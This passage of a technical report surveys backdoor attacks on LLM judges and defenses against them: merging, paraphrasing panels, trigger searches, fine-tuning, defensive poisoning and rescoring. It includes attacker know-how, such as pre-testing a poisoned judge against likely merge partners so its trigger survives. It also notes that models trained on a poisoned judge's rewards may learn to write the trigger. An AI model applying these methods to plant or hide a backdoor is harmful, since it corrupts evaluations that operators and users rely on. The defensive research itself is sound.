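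A short verdict also helps the attacker. Yuan and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often as the target output became longer, and a judge's score is a single digit. Many judges write feedback before the score, which could weaken the attack if the clean models in the merge make that feedback critical. But the poisoned examples in *BadJudge* paired critical feedback with a 5, so a judge can learn to give a 5 after critical feedback when the trigger is present.

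The attacker would also know more about the other models than these studies assumed. There are far fewer public judges than public language models, and a defender can only merge judges built on the same base. An attacker could download the judges a defender is likely to use, merge them with the poisoned one and check whether the backdoor survives before uploading it. The shortage of compatible judges also tends to keep merges small. Prometheus 2 combines only two judges, and SMOKE survived equal averages of two or three models.

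However, Pawlak and colleagues consider it harder to build a backdoor that survives merging when all the models perform the same task, as judges roughly do. Merge Hijacking and SMOKE merged their backdoored models with models trained for other tasks. Clean judges might counteract a false score of 5 more strongly than, say, a hate-speech classifier counteracts the answer "merging", so the success rates above 90% may overstate how well these attacks would work on judges.

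SMOKE is the least certain to carry over to judges. A chat model that refuses harmful requests usually still has the ability to answer them, so merging only has to disable the refusal. An unpoisoned judge has no hidden tendency to give a 5 to answers containing "cf", so the attacker would have to create one and then hide it. MergeBackdoor did this with classifiers, but it needed control of more than one model. Researchers could test whether a single poisoned judge is enough by merging one with a public judge at several weights and comparing the scores for the same answers with and without the trigger.

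## Choosing, combining and testing the defenses

An operator's access to the judge determines which defenses they can use. If the judge is behind a commercial interface, the operator can rewrite the candidate text, add other judges or put worked examples in the prompt. With open weights, the operator can also merge the judge with other models or fine-tune it further. An operator who controls the training can split the data among several judges, or retrain with harmless triggers added to the data (defensive poisoning). Access also limits testing, because the most useful test requires training a copy of the judge.

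### Planting a backdoor to test a defense

The operator doesn't know the attacker's trigger, but can plant a known one and test whether the defense stops it. The operator fine-tunes two copies of the judge, one on ordinary scored answers plus some that contain the trigger and are scored 5, and the other on the ordinary answers alone. *ToxScreen* includes a matched control like the second copy for every configuration, which separates the effect of the backdoor from that of the extra training.

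Both copies then score the same mediocre answers with and without the trigger, first undefended and then defended. The poisoned copy's verdicts give the attack success rate and the clean accuracy, and the control's rate of 5s on the same triggered answers is the natural rate. If A and N are the attack success and natural rates without the defense, and A′ and N′ the rates with it, the share of the backdoor's effect that remains is

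(A′ − N′) / (A − N).

An unpoisoned model can often produce the attacker's target output, even when that output is unusual. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, trained chat models to refuse requests written in an unusual sentence structure. The poisoned Llama-2-7B refused 87.2% of these requests, but an unpoisoned one also refused 33.0%. The unpoisoned model's refusals may be due to how the requests were rewritten to fit the structure, since one question about a car's average speed became a statement with no question in it.

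The operator should also confirm that the planted backdoor works before applying the defense, because any defense would look good against a backdoor that rarely works. In *ToxScreen*, the strongest backdoor for getting unsafe prompts labeled safe succeeded 100% of the time on three models but only 15% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B.

An operator who cannot train a commercial judge can run the test on an open judge instead. The result is a fair guide to how often a paraphraser removes the trigger, because that does not depend on the judge, but a poor guide to how the commercial judge would respond to whatever remains of the trigger.

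### How many items the test needs

Tong and colleagues used 80 prompts, which is enough to show that an attack works but not to measure small effects. The standard error of a rate p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this interval is too narrow for small tests. With 100 items, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time in their simulations. If an attack never succeeds in a test, the interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval.

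For 0 successes in n trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

With 80 trials this limit is 4.6%, so a true success rate of about 4% is compatible with the result. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 380 trials. Whether the extra trials are worthwhile depends on what the judge is for. On a leaderboard, an undeserved 5 on 4% of answers raises the mean by at most 0.16 points. But an attacker who can keep trying a content filter would need only 25 attempts on average to get through at that rate.

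Changes in clean accuracy are harder to measure. Merging raised the poisoned pointwise judge's clean accuracy from 45.0% to 53.8%, or from 36 to 43 correct verdicts out of 80. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.450 · 0.550/80 + 0.538 · 0.462/80) ≈ 7.9 points,

so the gain of 8.8 points is only about one standard error. Because both judges scored the same items, a better calculation uses the number of verdicts that changed. If merging corrected 11 verdicts and spoiled 4, the standard error is 4.7 points. If it corrected 21 and spoiled 14, the standard error is 7.3. The published totals fit either case, so an operator should keep the verdict on every item.

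To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss, an operator needs about 1,570 items per judge if the two judges score different items. If they score the same items, and one judge is right and the other wrong on a fifth of them, about 620 are enough. Ten answers to each of 80 prompts provide less information than 800 independent items, because answers to the same prompt tend to get similar scores. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for such clusters is unreliable in small tests.

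### One adaptive test for each defense

Testing a defense with a planted backdoor that wasn't designed to evade it gives only a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve. Each defense should therefore also be tested against a backdoor designed to get past it.

- For rewriting, run the triggered answers through the paraphraser before training the copy on them, so that it learns whatever survives.
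- For a panel, plant the same backdoor in most of the judges, as a poisoned public dataset would.
- For merging, enlarge the backdoor vector before the merge, or merge with a partner that has learned the same trigger from the same data.
- For fine-tuning, plant several backdoors, fine-tune each copy on public clean data, and test the defense on whichever backdoor survives best.

A rewriting defense also needs to be checked for backdoors triggered by the paraphraser's own style. Kim and Lee trained models to insult the user whenever GPT-4o had rewritten the request. The attack succeeded 83.5% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 60.6% on Qwen3-8B. It was not well hidden, since Llama's clean accuracy fell from 57.8% to 42.2%, perhaps because many ordinary requests already resemble GPT-4o's style. Comparing a judge's scores before and after paraphrasing should reveal such a backdoor, because even poor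 answers would score a 5 once paraphrased.

### A panel that rewrites only disputed answers

Rewriting every answer is slow and makes some honest scores less accurate. Instead, three judges could score each original answer, and the operator could rewrite it only if their scores differ by at least two points. The same judges would then score the rewritten version, and the median of those scores would be the verdict.

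If the judges disagree on a share d of the answers, the average number of model calls per answer is

3 + d · (1 + 3) = 3 + 4d.

Rewriting every answer before a single round of scoring takes four calls per answer, so rewriting only the disputed ones uses fewer calls only if fewer than 25% of answers are disputed. At 20%, 1,000 answers need 3,800 calls instead of 4,000. If a judge takes 5 seconds, the paraphraser takes 6, and the judges run in parallel, an undisputed answer takes 5 seconds and a disputed one takes 16. The average is 7.2 seconds, compared with 11 for rewriting everything.

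In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch measured the cost of 5,003 such calls, each giving a verdict on one rubric criterion. The total was about $1.83 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $4.16 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $20.50 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The total times imply roughly 3 to 6 seconds per call for Luna and Gemini and 20 to 40 for DeepSeek, and a panel takes at least as long as its slowest model. At these prices, 1,000 verdicts cost 37 cents with Luna alone and $5.29 with a panel of all three. Rewriting and rescoring a fifth of the answers raises the panel's cost to about $7, if a paraphrase costs as much as a Gemini verdict.

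Scoring the whole rubric in one request, instead of one criterion at a time, cut the cost for Luna and Gemini by about 45%. Extra judges are worth paying for only as protection against poisoning, because Rao and Callison-Burch found no condition in which the median of several judges was significantly more accurate than the best of them.

The next table shows how much protection the procedure gives. Without poisoning, the first two judges would give the answer a 2 and the third would give it a 1. Any poisoned judge gives it a 5.

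| Poisoned judges | Scores | Median | Rewritten? | Final score if rewriting removes the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2, 1 | 2 | no | 2 |
| 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 2 | yes | 2 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 1 | 5 | yes | 2 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | no | 5 |

Rewriting changes the verdict only when two of the three judges are poisoned. With one poisoned judge, the median is already right, and with three, the judges agree, so nothing is rewritten. To catch some cases where all three are poisoned, the operator can also rewrite a random 5% of undisputed answers, which adds only 0.16 calls per answer. In such a case, if the attacker submits 80 answers and rewriting removes the trigger 60% of the time, the chance that at least one score drops sharply after rewriting is 1 − 0.97⁸⁰, or about 91%. One such drop could be a paraphrasing error, but it justifies rewriting the rest of that candidate's answers.

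Some schemes reduce computation by calling fewer judges. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* describes one that learns from labeled examples which judges are useful for which kinds of item. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, with no judge under attack, it used 3.5 calls on average instead of 7 and was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the full panel.

Running a cheap judge first and sending only its low-confidence cases to a second judge is risky. A poisoned judge would probably give a triggered answer a 5 with high confidence, so that answer would never reach the second judge. Disagreement between judges is a safer signal than one judge's confidence.

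### How the defenses affect each other

If an operator merges all their judges, only one remains, and no other judge can outvote it if a backdoor survives. Merging also requires a common base model, while a panel needs judges with separate origins. An operator with nine judges, three on each of three base models, could combine the defenses by merging the judges within each base and letting the three merged judges vote. The vote would take three calls instead of nine. A single poisoned judge would have a weight of one third in its own merge, and if its backdoor survived, the other two merged judges would outvote it. The arrangement fails if judges on all three bases learned the same trigger from one dataset.

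A paraphraser that serves the whole panel is a single point of failure. If it copies the trigger, follows an instruction hidden in the candidate text or makes some other mistake, every judge receives the result. Suppose two of three judges are poisoned and a paraphraser keeps the trigger 40% of the time. With one paraphraser, the attack succeeds on 40% of the answers. With a different paraphraser for each judge, both poisoned judges must receive the trigger, which happens 16% of the time if the paraphrasers fail independently. But separate paraphrasers take three rewriting calls instead of one, and the judges may disagree because they read different texts.

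The order of the steps also matters. Fine-tuning before a merge can activate a hidden backdoor, so *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* recommends detecting and treating backdoors both before and after merging.

No published study seems to have combined rewriting, a panel of judges and weight merging to defend a poisoned judge. The closest result for judges is on prompt injection. In a thesis, Maloyan combined a perplexity check, an instruction filter and content moderation, and reported a figure of 42.1%, apparently the share of attacks that still got through.

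Kim and Lee tested Fine-mixing, a combined defense against backdoors, on chat models. It replaces a random half of the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean model, then fine-tunes the result on 128 clean examples. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, on Llama-2-7B with a backdoor that made the model insult the user or refuse to answer.

| Trigger | Insults: no defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-mixing | Refusals: no defense | Fine-tuning only | Fine-mixing |
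|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 83.5 | 80.3 | 10.1 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 69.3 |
| Syntax | 96.3 | 94.5 | 80.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 82.1 |
| Inserted sentence | 96.3 | 91.3 | 41.3 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o's style | 83.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 87.0 | 50.5 | 27.5 |

The combination always did better than fine-tuning alone, but it did not stop most of the syntax attacks or most of the refusals. It worked better on Qwen3-8B, where the "cf" trigger succeeded at most 3.2% of the time afterward, though the syntax trigger still succeeded 60% to 73% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test mixing without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning may have added little.

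### Finding out whether the judge is poisoned

Current detectors can find a single-word trigger under favorable conditions, but they cannot show that a judge is clean. *ToxScreen* (July 2026) tested them on about 800 poisoned models. Three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger never found the planted one, only strings that make almost any model misbehave. The single-token search described earlier did better, ranking the trigger in its top three in 17 of 28 cases.

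Its safety classifiers, which label prompts as safe or unsafe, are the models most like judges. The planted token made three of them label 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts as safe, and the matched clean models had no comparable token. On a fourth, built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the trigger's high rank was uninformative. A judge whose verdict changes with almost any added word is unfit for use whether or not it has a backdoor. On a fifth, built on OLMo-3-7B, the trigger ranked only 23rd.

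*ToxScreen* also describes a way to remove false alarms by measuring how strongly the input is coupled to the weights behind a behavior such as refusing. Real triggers weakened this coupling much more than other tokens that got the model to comply. A judge has no refusal behavior to measure, so an operator would first have to find the internal direction that corresponds to a high score.

Ordinary benchmarks provided weaker evidence of poisoning. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10 points in some poisoned models, while scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed. An operator needs a clean version of the same judge to notice such a shift.

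The token search needs only the judge's outputs, so it also works through a commercial interface. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million calls. A judge's operator could reduce this to 87,000 calls, or about $30 at Luna's price, by first trying each token on three mediocre answers and then testing the 100 most suspicious tokens on 150 prompts. A trigger as strong as "cf" with poisoned weights would produce a score of 5 on at least two of the three answers about 99% of the time. The search can't be extended even to two-token triggers, because there are 576 million ordered pairs of those tokens.

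### Fine-tuning and demonstrations

Tong and colleagues tried two other repairs on the pointwise judge with the trigger "cf". In one, they fine-tuned it further on clean data to try to remove the backdoor. In the other, they added five worked evaluations with explanations to the prompt, which requires no access to the weights. Each cell gives the attack success rate, the mean score of triggered answers and the clean accuracy.

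| Access | No repair | Continued fine-tuning | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 1.3%, 2.33, 55.0% | 2.5%, 2.46, 41.3% | 12.5%, 3.24, 41.3% |
| Malicious annotator | 25.0%, 2.96, 46.2% | 0%, 1.49, 36.2% | 0%, 1.59, 50.0% |
| Poisoned weights | 93.8%, 4.90, 45.0% | 6.3%, 2.79, 35.0% | 75.0%, 4.65, 25.0% |

With poisoned weights, fine-tuning removed most of the scores of 5, but the mean score stayed at 2.79, compared with 1.51 for the clean judge, so the attacker would still gain more than a point. Clean accuracy fell by 10 to 14 points in all three settings. Each drop could be due to chance, but together they suggest a real loss of accuracy.

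The demonstrations failed against poisoned weights and seem to have made web poisoning worse, raising the attacker's mean score by almost a point. They worked only against the malicious annotator, whose backdoor was weaker.

The amount of clean data probably matters. Fine-tuning on new clean reviews completely removed the backdoor from Li and colleagues' paper reviewer, but fine-tuning on 128 examples did almost nothing against most of Kim and Lee's backdoors. An operator with thousands of trustworthy scored answers can reasonably try fine-tuning, while one with only a hundred should use them for testing.

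### Retraining with harmless triggers

To use defensive poisoning, the defender must control training, including the dataset that may contain the attacker's examples. Kim and Lee add four triggers of their own, such as "mn" and "bb", each to 1% of the examples, and pair each trigger with a meaningless string of words. The model then learns the attacker's and defender's triggers in a partly shared way. The directions in which the two kinds of trigger shifted the model's internal state overlapped by 25% to 37%, compared with less than 0.1% for random directions.

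A second round of training on 128 clean examples teaches the model to ignore the defender's triggers, and the attacker's trigger loses its effect too. This round minimizes

CE(x, y) − λ · log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d)),

where x is a request, y its normal answer, x_d the request with a defensive trigger and y_d the meaningless string. CE is the ordinary training loss, π the probability the model gives to an answer, σ the logistic function and λ a weight of 0.1. The second term rewards the model for preferring the normal answer despite the trigger.

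Attack success fell to at most 3.7% for all four triggers and both behaviors on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's clean accuracy was 77% to 89%, compared with 90% for a model that was never poisoned. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the defense depended heavily on the number of defensive triggers. With four defensive triggers, the attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time. With one, the syntax attack succeeded 99.1% of the time, and with six, the four attacks succeeded between 38.5% and 97.2% of the time. An operator would have to find the right number for their own judge by planting test backdoors. Kim and Lee also didn't test a model with several attackers' triggers at once.

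*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a trigger chosen by the defender to 20% to 30% of the training examples and gives those examples new labels. After training, the operator keeps adding the trigger to every input and accepts only the new labels. For a judge, the new labels might be the original scores plus five, so a 2 would become a 7, and the operator would subtract five from each score. On film reviews, the method cut attack success from nearly 100% to between 0.3% and 14%, with accuracy of about 96% on clean inputs.

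No one has tried either method on a judge. The relabeled examples in *P2P* would need particular care, because if some contained "cf" with a false 5, the judge could learn to give "cf" a 10.

### Replacing the judge and rescoring past results

If a trustworthy judge is available, replacing the suspect one is usually better than repairing it. The new judge should have a different base model and different training data. If the operator kept the original answers, the new judge can rescore them cheaply. At the prices above, 100,000 verdicts cost about $37 with Luna and $410 with Gemini.

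Some judges are stricter than others, so most scores will shift. The operator should look for candidates whose scores fall much further than the rest and read some of their answers for a common word, phrase or style. A large drop alone doesn't prove an attack, because the old judge may have favored a candidate's style for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

The old rubric needs checking too, because a new judge using an altered rubric would repeat the old judge's errors. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack that changes only the rubric's wording. It reduced a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9% while results on standard benchmarks stayed good, and the altered rubrics also misled other judges.

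Rescoring does not help a model that was trained on the poisoned judge's rewards. That model may have learned to write the trigger, and people may already rely on the model in other systems. The operator should return to a version of the model saved before the poisoned judge was used and retrain it with the new judge.
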